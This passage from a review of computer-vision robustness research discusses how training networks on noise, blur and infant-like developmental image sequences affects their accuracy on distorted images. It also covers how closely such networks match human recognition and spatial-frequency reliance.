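Resemblance therefore explains much of why noise training scores well on ImageNet-C, including part of the gain on glass blur, which randomly swaps nearby pixels. It explains the gains on pixelation and JPEG compression less well. These were among the distortions that noise training helped most, yet distance predicted error poorly for both. Mintun and colleagues did not test uniform and salt-and-pepper noise at the strengths used in the 2018 study, so their results don't show whether resemblance explains that study's result.

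### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *AR2*, Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025) fine-tuned networks on clean images and one ImageNet-C distortion at a time, and trained each network to base its answer on the same parts of a photograph before and after distortion. They report that training a network on one distortion this way rarely made it worse on others. This contrasts with the losses reported in 2018 and suggests that specialization need not be harmful when training starts from a good network and includes clean images. However, their main ImageNet-C score doesn't measure generalization across distortions, because they trained a separate network for each distortion and tested it on that same distortion.

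*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a test of a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and relates every patch to all the others. The experimenters fine-tuned separate copies on three levels of Gaussian blur and three levels of Gaussian noise. Training on either distortion made little or no difference to accuracy on the other. Dodge and Karam found much the same with convolutional networks in 2017, so the lack of transfer isn't limited to that design. But each copy of the transformer trained on only 10,000 photographs, whereas the ResNet-50 that gained 8 points on defocus blur trained on noisy versions of ImageNet for at least 30 epochs. Fine-tuning the transformer for as long, with clean images mixed in, would show whether it can make the same gain.

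## Training on noise and blur as a model of human experience

The experiments so far judged noise training by how much it improved a network's accuracy. It may also make a network a better model of human vision. People see many degraded images in daily life, so a network trained on such images might fail where people fail. Hojin Jang, Devin McCormack and Frank Tong of Vanderbilt University tested this idea in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*.

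### Two kinds of noise

Jang, McCormack and Tong compared 20 people with eight standard networks, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. All of them classified 800 greyscale ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories such as bison, owl, jeep and teapot. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and answered on a keyboard.

Some pictures had Gaussian noise, also known as white noise, and others had spatially correlated noise. To make the correlated noise, the researchers averaged the strength of each stripe pattern across the 800 photographs and gave the patterns random positions. This noise has the same balance of coarse and fine variation as a photograph but no sharp edges.

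They combined photograph and noise as a weighted average:

$$T = wS + (1-w)N$$

Here $S$ is a pixel's brightness in the photograph, $N$ its brightness in the noise image, and $w$ the signal-to-signal-plus-noise ratio. At $w = 0$ the picture is only noise, and at $w = 1$ it is only the photograph. If $w$ is 0.25, a pixel with a brightness of 0.8 in the photograph and 0.4 in the noise becomes 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. The recognition threshold was the value of $w$ at which a fitted S-shaped curve crossed 50% accuracy, so a lower threshold is better. These are the averages:

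| Observer | Gaussian noise | Spatially correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Standard networks | 0.535 | 0.446 |

People outperformed the networks on both types of noise. People needed less signal with Gaussian noise than with correlated noise, but seven of the eight networks performed worse with Gaussian noise.

Which noise was harder depends on how strong the experimenters made each one, and they did not match the two. A safer comparison uses the ratio of noise to signal, $(1-w)/w$. At their thresholds for Gaussian noise, people tolerated a ratio of 2.92 and networks 0.87, a difference of about 3.4 times. With correlated noise, people tolerated only about 1.8 times as much as networks. The networks' disadvantage was therefore about twice as large with Gaussian noise. This result would hold even if the correlated noise had been weaker by some constant factor, although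 people and networks might then have found the same noise harder. The figure of 3.4 is close to the 2017 Tübingen result, in which people tolerated uniform noise 3.5 to 6 times as wide as networks did.

### Averaging over neighbouring pixels

Jang, McCormack and Tong think standard networks fail to combine information over large enough areas. Averaging the brightness of an 8 by 8 square of pixels cuts the typical error from Gaussian noise to one eighth. Correlated noise pushes neighbouring pixels in the same direction, so averaging removes little of it. An observer who relies on averages over broad areas will therefore cope much better with Gaussian noise than with correlated noise.

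For an observer who relies on fine detail, Gaussian noise should be harder than correlated noise. Gaussian noise covers fine edges and textures, whereas correlated noise has little strength at high frequencies and leaves them visible. The thresholds are consistent with people relying on broad areas and the networks relying on fine detail. The researchers had not expected this result from the networks, because averaging is easy for a network.

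### A network trained on both noises

The Vanderbilt researchers tested whether training would change this by fine-tuning a VGG-19, pretrained on ImageNet, on 20,800 photographs from the 16 categories. They first trained with a single noise level, and stronger noise improved accuracy on noisy pictures but reduced it on clean ones. Mixing in clean pictures made the network accurate on both. Training worked best with noisy pictures at $w = 0.2$, while at 0.1 the task became too hard to learn well. They trained the final network on clean pictures and on both types of noise, with $w$ ranging from 0.2 to 0.99.

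It had lower thresholds than all 20 people and all eight standard networks for both types of noise. It also did better with Gaussian noise than with correlated noise, as people do. This similarity is only moderate evidence that it works like human vision, because any system that learns to remove both types of noise may do better with Gaussian noise.

Predicting which pictures people find hard is a stricter test. Twenty new participants watched each of the 800 photographs emerge from Gaussian noise, with $w$ rising by 0.025 every 400 milliseconds. They stopped the sequence when they felt able to name the object, and earned more for correct answers given early. They were right 90.3% of the time. The researchers tested the networks on each picture with 50 different noise patterns at every noise level, and recorded the level at which accuracy reached 90%.

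Across pictures, the noise-trained network's thresholds correlated with people's at 0.53. The correlation was 0.24 for a VGG-19 given the same amount of extra training on clean pictures, so practice with the 16 categories doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers split the participants into two random groups of ten, the groups' average thresholds correlated at 0.94. Squaring these correlations shows that the noise-trained network accounts for 28% of the variation in people's thresholds between pictures, the network trained on clean pictures for 6%, and another group of people for 88%.

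Participants also marked the parts of each picture that had helped them. Under noise, the parts the noise-trained network relied on matched these more closely than the standard network's did, according to a method that traces a network's answer back to the pixels. In a commentary on the study, *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, Thompson (2021) notes that some researchers dispute whether such methods are valid.

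The researchers then compared each layer's response to a clean picture with its response to a noisy version. In the standard VGG-19, the difference grew from layer to layer. In the noise-trained network, it shrank for Gaussian noise, as expected from repeated averaging, and stayed about the same for correlated noise. The two networks hardly differed in the first three layers, whereas Dodge and Karam had found that most of the useful adjustment to noise or blur happened early in the network. Both findings could be right if the important changes begin soon after the third layer and their benefit builds up in later layers.

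Brain scans of eight people showed a similar pattern. In early visual areas and in two of three higher ones, it was easier to tell from brain activity which object a person was viewing when the noise was Gaussian than when it was correlated. The researchers also compared which pictures produced similar responses in the brain and in each network. From the fourth layer onwards, the noise-trained network matched the brain better than the standard network did.

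### What noise training helped with

Training on only Gaussian noise or only correlated noise helped mainly with that type of noise. But networks trained on Gaussian noise, with or without correlated noise, also did well on salt-and-pepper noise. Networks trained only on correlated noise improved on high-pass images but got somewhat worse on blurred ones. Networks trained on both types improved about as much on high-pass images without losing accuracy on blurred ones.

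Spatial frequency can explain the effects of correlated noise. The noise hides broad shading, so a network has to rely more on fine edges, which high-pass filtering preserves and blur removes.

The success on salt-and-pepper noise contradicts the 2018 failure and casts doubt on one explanation from Rusak and colleagues, that the noise in the 2018 training was too strong. The Gaussian noise here had a standard deviation of one sixth of the brightness range. At $w = 0.2$ the picture contains four times as much noise as signal, equivalent to a standard deviation of $4 \times 1/6 \approx 0.67$ on a full-contrast photograph. That is stronger than Rusak and colleagues' 0.5 and about equal to the noise in the 2018 test. Strong noise in training therefore doesn't always prevent transfer, although a quarter of the 2018 training pictures had even stronger noise. Both successful experiments also started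 from a pretrained network, while the 2018 networks started from random weights.

Thompson argues that an experiment with two types of noise can't settle how networks generalize, since the Tübingen researchers used many more distortions and found pairs that look alike to people, but where training on one doesn't help networks with the other. This is a reasonable warning against drawing a general rule from the experiment, but one success with salt-and-pepper noise is enough to show that the 2018 failure was not inevitable.

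In the last test, Jang, McCormack and Tong trained a version of VGG-19 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with both kinds of noise, then compared it with a standard network on web photographs of eight types of vehicle, 102 taken in bad weather and 102 in clear conditions. The two networks did equally well on the clear photographs, but the noise-trained one was significantly more accurate on the bad-weather ones, mostly those that people had rated as moderately or strongly noisy. Rusak and colleagues had found little change on artificial snow and fog after training on Gaussian noise alone. Correlated noise looks more like fog, which might explain the difference, but Jang and colleagues did not test how much each kind of noise contributed.

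### People who practise on noise

Noise training is more convincing as a model of human experience if people also learn from noisy pictures. In *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, Jang and Tong (2025) gave 20 people four sessions of practice on 800 pictures in Gaussian noise. Afterwards, the participants could recognize new pictures in stronger noise than before.

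In a second experiment, 16 people practised on eight kinds of animal and 16 others on eight kinds of vehicle and household object. The animal group improved on new pictures of animals but not on the other categories. The vehicle and object group showed the same pattern, although the difference between its trained and untrained categories was not statistically significant (p = 0.099). Participants apparently learned what particular things look like in noise, rather than a general way of removing it.

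Standard networks given the same practice improved on both sets of categories, though more on the trained one. Jang and Tong then trained networks on moderate noise, with $w$ between 0.6 and 1, until the networks matched the accuracy people had before practice. Further practice helped these networks only with the trained categories, as it did for people. Jang and Tong matched the starting accuracy by design, so only the later pattern of learning is evidence about people's earlier experience. That pattern is consistent with earlier exposure to noise, but a network made robust in some other way might also show it. The participants practised and took the test with the same kind of noise, so the experiment doesn't show whether human practice carries over to another distortion.

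### Mixing blurred and sharp pictures

Blur is much more common than noise in ordinary vision. Things away from the centre of gaze look coarse, and things much nearer or farther than the point of focus look blurred. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight network designs from random weights on greyscale ImageNet photographs. Each design had a standard version and versions trained on a weak or a strong mix of blur:

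| Standard deviation of blur, in pixels | Weak mix | Strong mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sharp) | 69.4% | 20% |
| 1 | 21.3% | 20% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 2.0% | none |
| 4 | 0.6% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | none |
| 8 | none | 20% |

The weak mix came from eye-tracking recordings of people ordering coffee, making a sandwich and walking about. It is an estimate of how out of focus each thing was just before they looked at it. The strong mix represents the loss of resolution away from the centre of gaze.

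Jang and Tong tested the networks on the 15 distortions of ImageNet-C and its four extra ones. They found significant gains on 14 of the 19. The strong mix gave large improvements on five kinds of blur and four kinds of pixel noise, and also helped with elastic stretching, JPEG compression and pixelation. It did not help with contrast, saturation, spatter, brightness, fog, frost or snow. The weak mix raised accuracy at least a little on all 19.

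To find out why, the researchers measured which stripe patterns each unit responded to most strongly. For units in blur-trained networks, these patterns had lower spatial frequencies (wider stripes) than for units in standard networks. This fits most of the results, because pixel noise, compression and pixelation mainly damage fine detail and leave the broad structure of a picture usable. Relying on coarse structure does not help with reduced contrast, which weakens all frequencies equally.

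In 2018, however, training a network on blur had helped it with very faint images. That training used blur of up to 40 pixels instead of 8. Such heavy blur also removes most of an image's contrast, so the network may have learned to handle faint images as well as blurred ones.

The gain on noise is harder to reconcile with the Arizona State experiments, in which fine-tuning on blur barely changed accuracy on noise. The most likely reason for the difference is the amount of training. Dodge and Karam fine-tuned on small datasets, while Jang and Tong trained on blurred pictures from the beginning, for 70 passes through all of ImageNet. Jang and Tong also trained three vision transformers with blur and found greater overall robustness on ImageNet-C. The 2026 transformers that showed almost no transfer between blur and noise trained on only 10,000 photographs, which now looks like a better explanation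 for the lack of transfer than their design. Jang and Tong's results also show that starting from random weights doesn't always prevent transfer.

### Two studies of blur training

Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion a year earlier in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*. They mainly used AlexNet with 16 categories and about 40,500 training pictures. In each batch they blurred half of the pictures by 4 pixels and left the rest sharp. They also collected 6,817 answers from 170 people online.

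The network trained on this mix tolerated a wide range of blur about as well as people did. A network trained only on blurred pictures did well only at about the level of blur it had trained on. But the mix gave little or no help with three other kinds of image:

- Band-pass images that keep only fine outlines. People still recognized these well, while all the networks did poorly.
- Pictures with alternate square tiles covered in grey. People lose only a little accuracy on these, but the networks lost a lot, with or without blur training.
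- Cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of a clock. People nearly always name the shape. Blur training made the network do so only slightly more often.

Jang and Tong, by contrast, found a large change on cue-conflict images. When their networks trained on strong blur gave an answer that matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape more than 60% of the time. The two studies disagree about whether blur training makes networks use an object's overall shape, as people do. They don't conflict on noise or compression, which Yoshihara and colleagues did not test.

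The 2023 and 2024 results may differ because of the strongest blur used in training. The 2023 blur was no stronger than 4 pixels, while a fifth of the strong mix in 2024 had a blur of 8 pixels. Yoshihara and colleagues tried varying the blur at random between 0 and 4 pixels and training on 1,000 classes, but neither change produced human-like results. The 2024 networks also learned from greyscale pictures, which may have contributed to the difference. Testing networks trained on the strong mix with the covered tiles and fine outlines would show whether the benefit extends to those images.

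Yoshihara and colleagues also tested whether tolerance to blur carries over from one category to another. When they left the blurred pictures of one category out of training, the network got 19% of that category's blurred pictures right, compared with 78% for the other categories. Chance was 6.25%. When they left out the blurred pictures of eight categories, accuracy on those fell to 5%. That version of the test is somewhat unfair, because the network could learn that a blurred picture always belongs to one of the other eight categories. But even 19% is low, and it resembles the finding that people's practice with noisy animals did not help them with vehicles.

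### From blurred to sharp, as in infancy

A baby's vision starts out very blurred, with weak colour and poor sensitivity to contrast, and improves over months and years. Babies therefore see blurred images before sharp ones, rather than a random mix of the two. Some researchers think this order is useful because it makes the visual system learn broad structure before fine detail is available. In 2018 a group led by Lukas Vogelsang reported that a network trained first on blurred faces and then on sharp ones could recognize faces over a wide range of blur.

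The same order works much less well for objects. When Yoshihara and colleagues reduced the blur from 4 pixels to none over the first 40 of 60 epochs, the network was hardly more robust to blur than a standard one. It probably lost the ability to use coarse information during the last 20 epochs, when all the pictures were sharp.

As children grow, their basic visual skills become harder to change, which might protect what they learned early. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha (2025), in *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development*, imitated this by lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. They trained AlexNet on blurred ImageNet pictures for 50 epochs, then on sharp ones for another 50. With a constant learning rate, the network did better overall on sharp and blurred pictures than networks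 trained in the reverse order or on only one kind of picture, but it still did much worse on blurred pictures than on sharp ones. Lowering the rate halfway through added at most 6 percentage points. Vogelsang and colleagues think the sequence is probably worse than mixing blurred and sharp pictures throughout.

Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, dealt with forgetting by continuing to show some blurred pictures. On the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, their training began with 13 epochs at a blur of 2 pixels, then 27 epochs mostly at 1 pixel. During the remaining 160 epochs, 80% of the pictures were sharp and 20% had one of the earlier blur levels. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the 15 ImageNet-C distortions to CIFAR-10. These are error rates in percent for a ResNet-18:

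| Training | Clean pictures | Distorted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp pictures only | 5.4 | 24.6 |
| Blurred to sharp, with earlier blur repeated | 6.6 | 17.6 |
| Blurred to sharp, without repetition | 20.2 | 23.5 |
| 20% blurred pictures throughout | 6.2 | 18.0 |

The full sequence reduced errors on distorted pictures by 7.0 points, but keeping 20% of the training pictures blurred throughout reduced them by 6.6. The order therefore added little to the benefit of including blurred pictures. Raj and colleagues attribute the poor result without repetition to forgetting. Forgetting would explain errors on blurred pictures, but not the 20.2% error rate on clean ones, since the network had just trained on clean pictures for 180 epochs.

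The sequence lowered errors on most distortions, including noise, snow and frost, but raised them on brightness and contrast. Strong blur training also failed on contrast, among other distortions, in 2024. On ImageNet-100-C, which uses larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-18's average error fell from 53.7% to 49.2%, but its error on clean pictures rose from 13.1% to 15.2%.

Better evidence that order matters comes from networks that learn without labels. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on video from a camera worn on a child's head. The networks learned to respond similarly to neighbouring frames and to altered copies of the same frame. Over the first 30% of training, the pictures went from nearly grey to full colour and from blurred to sharp, and the rest of training was standard. The researchers then fitted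 a simple classifier for 15 ImageNet categories on top of each network. The scores below are normalized average errors on the ImageNet-C distortions, so lower is better. SimCLR and DINO are two methods of learning without labels.

| Method and network | Infant-like order first | Same stages shuffled first | Standard training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, vision transformer | 71.5 | 80.2 | 77.0 |
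| SimCLR, ResNet | 64.8 | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| DINO, vision transformer | 70.3 | 77.5 | 70.2 |
| DINO, ResNet | 66.7 | 89.6 | 77.4 |

The infant-like order beat the shuffled one by 7 to 23 points. It also beat standard training in three of the four cases and tied with it in the fourth. The standard training in the later phase usually includes some random blurring and removal of colour, which may have kept the networks from forgetting. The experiments were small, with about 35,000 video frames, and the averages include kinds of blur that resemble the training. Still, the results suggest that order can matter more when a network has no labels to learn from.

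Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, used the most detailed model of visual development. They collected measurements of sharpness, colour vision and contrast sensitivity from birth to age 25 and changed the training pictures to match. In the main version, one epoch stood for two months of life. To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, they split each picture into its stripe patterns and deleted those whose power fell below a threshold:

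$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

Here $t$ is the simulated age in months, $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest pattern, and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how much disappears at birth, and $\lambda$ affects how quickly the threshold falls. If $\beta$ is 0.0001 and $C_t$ is 0, every pattern with less than one ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power disappears. As $C_t$ approaches 1, the threshold approaches zero and the whole picture returns.

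A ResNet-50 trained this way came close to human accuracy on blurred objects and faces. Lu and colleagues also tested it on 16 other distortions. At high levels of distortion, it was about twice as accurate as a standard ResNet-50 on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on image-quality distortions such as pixelation and JPEG compression. It lost about 4 percentage points of accuracy on clean pictures.

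When the researchers trained networks on one aspect of development at a time, contrast sensitivity contributed most to robustness. Blur and colour development helped with some kinds of blur and with JPEG compression, but hardly at all with noise or weather. Strong blur training did help with noise in 2024. The blur-only network here may have forgotten what it had learned, because sharpness develops earlier than contrast sensitivity and so much of its later training was on sharp pictures.

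The contrast step also closely resembles the method of Hossain and colleagues, which deletes weak frequency components and improved accuracy on noise without any developmental order. Deleting weak components may therefore help regardless of when it happens in training. Lu and colleagues did compare their sequence with a randomly ordered version, and the developmental order produced more human-like answers on cue-conflict images. They compared the two for shape and texture, not for the 16 distortions.

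## Noise in single bands of spatial frequency

Jang and Tong's blur-trained networks probably coped better with noise and compression because they relied more on coarse structure, which low spatial frequencies carry. Critical band masking, a method from research on hearing, directly measures which frequencies an observer uses, whether the observer is a person or a network. An experimenter adds noise at only some frequencies and counts how many pictures the observer still recognizes. If noise in one range greatly reduces recognition and equally strong noise elsewhere has little effect, the observer relies on that range.

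### How to read the width of a band

Researchers count spatial frequency in cycles per image, so a pattern of 28 cycles has 28 light and 28 dark stripes across the picture. An octave is a doubling of frequency, such as the range from 28 to 56 cycles. To confine noise to that octave, researchers split ordinary Gaussian noise into stripe patterns of different frequencies, delete those outside the range and add the rest to the picture.

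Photographs have roughly equal power in each octave, because higher octaves contain more patterns but each one is weaker. Adding noise of the same strength to every octave therefore gives each about the same ratio of image power to noise power, so the bands can be compared fairly.

For each band, the experimenter finds the noise strength that lowers accuracy to 50%. The less noise it takes, the more sensitive the observer is to that band. Sensitivity usually rises to a peak and then falls as frequency increases. The observer's bandwidth is the distance in octaves between the two frequencies where sensitivity is half its peak. If sensitivity peaks at 32 cycles and drops to half at 16 and 64, the bandwidth is $\log_2(64/16) = 2$ octaves.

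### Fourteen people and 76 networks

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, had 14 people and 76 networks sort greyscale ImageNet photographs at 20% contrast into the 16 categories of the Tübingen experiments. Each noise pattern occupied one of seven octave-wide bands, centred on frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles, and had a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16. The human participants worked online and had unlimited time for each of 1,100 pictures.

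The researchers scored each band from 0, if even the strongest noise left accuracy above 50%, to 4, if the weakest noise was enough. They then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven scores. If the curve has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ octaves, its width at half height is

$$2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4} \approx 2.35\,\sigma.$$

$\sigma$ was 0.42 for people and 1.69 for ResNet-50, which gives widths of 1.0 and 4.0 octaves. Both curves peaked near 40 cycles, so the human band runs from about 28 to 56 cycles, and ResNet-50's starts at about 10. Its upper edge would be near 156 cycles, but that is an extrapolation, because a picture 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles of vertical stripes. Subramanian and colleagues report widths from 2.30 to 5.98 octaves for the networks. The networks failed on noise both coarser and finer than the human band, which people could ignore.

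The estimate of the human width is imprecise. The fitted curve is close to 2 at 28 and 56 cycles and close to 0 at the other five frequencies, and two nonzero scores aren't enough to determine a width precisely. When the researchers fitted each person separately, the average width was 1.43 octaves. The scale is also coarse for networks, and the published fits for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are identical.

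Later measurements also suggest a somewhat wider human band. In *Influence of background on the spatial-frequency channel for object recognition*, Subramanian, Majaj and Pelli (2024) found that removing the background from the pictures widened the band from 1 to about 1.5 octaves, so the width depends partly on the picture. In *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*, Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues (2026) put the behavioural width at 1.5 octaves. They also scanned people's brains and tested how much noise in each band interfered with identifying the picture from brain activity. The width stayed at about 2 octaves from the first visual area of the cortex to the later ones, but the later areas tolerated more noise. The researchers suggest that the first area selects the band and later areas clean up the signal.

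### Are narrow bands better?

The 2023 study suggested that networks with narrower bands might be more robust. Networks with narrower bands did show a stronger preference for shape over texture on cue-conflict images. Band width alone accounted for 29% of the variation in this preference between networks, and width, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51%.

The opposite pattern held for adversarial robustness, which is accuracy on pictures that an attacker has subtly altered to fool the network. Among networks trained on such attacks, those with wider bands were more robust, and the same three measures accounted for 66% of the variation in robustness. That figure comes from an unusually strong attack, which could change each colour value by up to 0.1. With a more common limit of about 0.016, width and robustness were no longer related in these networks.

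Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, repeated the comparison with 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. They used every ImageNet validation photograph and all 1,000 classes, and measured accuracy on ImageNet-C and on the new distortions of Mintun and colleagues. The centre of the band was unrelated to any kind of accuracy. Its width was related to ordinary and adversarial robustness in opposite directions, but their text is inconsistent about the direction of each relationship. There were many exceptions, and the best networks were often not those with the narrowest bands. Networks with some ability to recognize high-pass images tended to be more accurate on everything except adversarial attacks, so it isn't generally true that robust networks ignore fine detail.

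The claim that all networks have wide bands lasted about a year. Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *VFA*, tested more than 1,200 models and found narrower bands in larger ones and in those trained on more categories. They also measured accuracy on the 17 sets of distorted or otherwise altered pictures from the 2021 Tübingen study. In these examples, BEiT-V2 is a vision transformer, and OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, which learns from web images and their captions:

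| Observer | Band width in octaves | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 73.0% |
| BEiT-V2, 1,000 ImageNet classes | 2.11 | 73.3% |
| BEiT-V2, also trained on 22,000 classes | 0.83 | 75.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 2.89 | 69.3% |
| OpenCLIP, fine-tuned on 1,000 classes | 3.75 | 71.8% |

The extra training narrowed BEiT-V2's band to less than half its original width but raised accuracy by only 2.3 points. Fine-tuning OpenCLIP raised accuracy by about as much but widened the band. Across all the models, the correlation between width and accuracy was −0.4, so width accounted for 16% of the variation in accuracy.

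A wide band may even be sensible, since useful information is spread over many frequencies. *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers* (Peiris, Patel and Murray, 2026) compared 18 networks with ideal observers, which are calculations that make the best possible use of the information in a picture. The networks' bands averaged about two octaves. The ideal observers were most sensitive to the lowest frequencies, and their sensitivity fell off gradually at higher ones, without forming a band. Networks therefore use too few of the informative frequencies.

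The strongest evidence against the narrow-band idea comes from an experiment that changed the frequencies networks rely on. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) first studied networks trained to respond to pictures somewhat as the human brain does. The more these networks relied on the range from 28 to 56 cycles, the better they resisted attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The researchers then trained new networks to rely on that range by scrambling the positions of stripe patterns at all other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training pictures. These networks became less robust to attacks. Training networks to rely on low frequencies improved robustness modestly. The result shows that even a very high correlation between reliance on a frequency band and robustness can be misleading, though Shao and colleagues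 did not test blur, noise or fog.

### Blurring the pictures given to a network

Filtering a network's input can also make it use human-like frequencies, without retraining. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the test pictures before giving them to a large OpenCLIP model. A blur of 2.5 pixels raised the model's average error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with an average of 0.43 between people. The model's accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, which matches human accuracy. The researchers chose this blur based on its benchmark results, but a filter based on separate measurements of human contrast sensitivity at 200 milliseconds gave almost the same error consistency, 0.365.

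This is hard to square with a human band centred on 40 cycles. A blur of $\sigma$ pixels multiplies the amplitude of a pattern with $f$ cycles, in a picture $N$ pixels wide, by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2/N^2}.$$

In an image 224 pixels wide, the 2.5-pixel blur that made OpenCLIP's errors most human-like leaves 78% of the contrast at 10 cycles per image but only 2% at 40 cycles, the centre of the human band. People can also recognize pictures without that band. In 2018 they recognized half of the pictures blurred by 7 pixels, which have practically nothing left above 28 cycles.

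This is probably partly because adding noise to a band tests whether an observer can ignore the noise, while filtering tests whether the observer can do without the detail it removes. Someone who normally uses 28 to 56 cycles may switch to coarser structure when the finer structure is missing, but still be unable to ignore noise in that band. Viewing time may also matter, since the Tübingen pictures appeared for 200 milliseconds and the band-masking pictures stayed up until the participant answered.

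### Maps of error by frequency

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) used even narrower noise to study how training changes a network. They added a single stripe pattern to every test picture, recorded the error rate, and repeated this for patterns of other frequencies and orientations. A Fourier error map shows the results as a grid of colours, with the coarsest patterns in the middle and finer ones further out. On ImageNet, the added pattern typically changed each colour value by about 0.07.

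A standard ResNet-50 made many errors with all but the coarsest patterns. Another ResNet-50, trained with Gaussian noise of up to 0.4 on all its pictures, made far fewer errors with fine patterns and more with the coarsest ones. Yin and colleagues concluded that noise training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on coarse structure.

This should help with distortions that mainly affect fine detail and hurt with those that affect broad shading. To classify a distortion, the researchers subtracted the original picture from the distorted one and measured the frequencies in the difference. Pixel noise and most blurs count as high-frequency by this measure, at least compared with photographs, and fog and contrast loss as low-frequency. They tested the prediction on ImageNet-C distortions without JPEG compression. They also trained networks behind fixed filters, one low-pass and one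 very mild high-pass, and a network with AutoAugment, a varied mix of image edits from which they had removed changes in brightness and contrast. These are accuracies in percent:

| Test distortion | Standard | Gaussian noise | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 39.8 | 58.0 |
| Impulse noise | 42.1 | 67.9 | 47.4 | 37.4 | 58.3 |
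| Glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 34.6 | 50.7 |
| Defocus blur | 50.2 | 52.9 | 58.0 | 44.1 | 54.1 |
| JPEG compression | 66.3 | 70.0 | 56.9 | 63.9 | 68.9 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 | 56.6 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 | 65.3 |

Noise training raised accuracy on noise, blur and compression, and lowered it by 9.8 points on fog and 8.7 on contrast. The filter results are better evidence that frequency causes this pattern, because the filters change the available frequencies without adding noise. The low-pass filter raised accuracy on noise and blur and lowered it on fog and contrast, and the high-pass filter did the reverse. JPEG compression is an exception, because the low-pass filter lowered accuracy on it even though compression mainly damages fine detail.

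AutoAugment improved all seven, so a gain on noise doesn't require a loss on fog. The loss also depends on the method of noise training, since Rusak and colleagues' network lost only 2 points on fog.

Tests on newer models are broadly consistent with these results. According to *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), training CLIP on adversarial attacks makes its first layer amplify low frequencies and suppress high ones. *FastDINOv2* (2025) reports error maps for a model trained without labels, starting with coarse images. The model made far fewer errors than the usual version with fairly coarse patterns, but more with some finer ones. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) reports that in models that take both pictures and text, the wording of the prompt changes which frequencies the model's attention favours.

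### Predicting which distortions transfer

If frequency explained transfer, training on noise should help with blur and training on blur should help with noise, because both teach a network to recognize images without fine detail. This is mostly right about the direction of the effect, but the size of the gain is unpredictable. Jang and Tong's blur-trained networks improved on noise, while Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network gained 10.3 points on glass blur, 2.7 on defocus blur and nothing on zoom blur. Short fine-tuning produced almost no transfer in the Arizona State experiments or in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. The latter treats blur and noise as opposites, calling blur low-frequency because it leaves the low frequencies in place. Frequency content can therefore predict either transfer or no transfer, depending on whether a distortion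 is classified by the frequencies it changes or by those it leaves.

The theory correctly predicts that noise training can hurt accuracy on fog. It should also predict that training on low-frequency noise helps, but accuracy dropped when Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with "fog noise", random noise that has the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% on the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the heaviest, even though the network became more robust to single coarse stripe patterns. This result also makes it less likely that the Vanderbilt network did better on bad-weather photographs because correlated noise resembles fog.

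Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore fine detail, but not broad shading, where photographs have most of their content. Another likely reason is that matching strength at every frequency doesn't make two distortions alike. Contrast reduction shows this most clearly. With the formula $x' = cx + (1-c)/2$, the difference between the distorted and original pictures is

$$x' - x = -(1-c)\left(x - \tfrac12\right),$$

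which is a faint negative of the photograph itself. It counts as low-frequency only because photographs do. Random noise with the same spectrum would cover parts of the object, whereas contrast reduction covers nothing. Fog also lowers contrast, so a network that has learned to ignore random clouds may still be unprepared for it.

The frequency explanation fails most clearly for uniform and salt-and-pepper noise. Both act on each pixel independently, so their spectra are nearly identical, and their overall strengths were also similar at the levels tested in 2018. Networks trained on one still performed near chance on the other, although the explanation implies that the training should have transferred. A spectrum shows how strong the noise is at each frequency, but not whether that strength comes from small changes to every pixel or large changes to a few.

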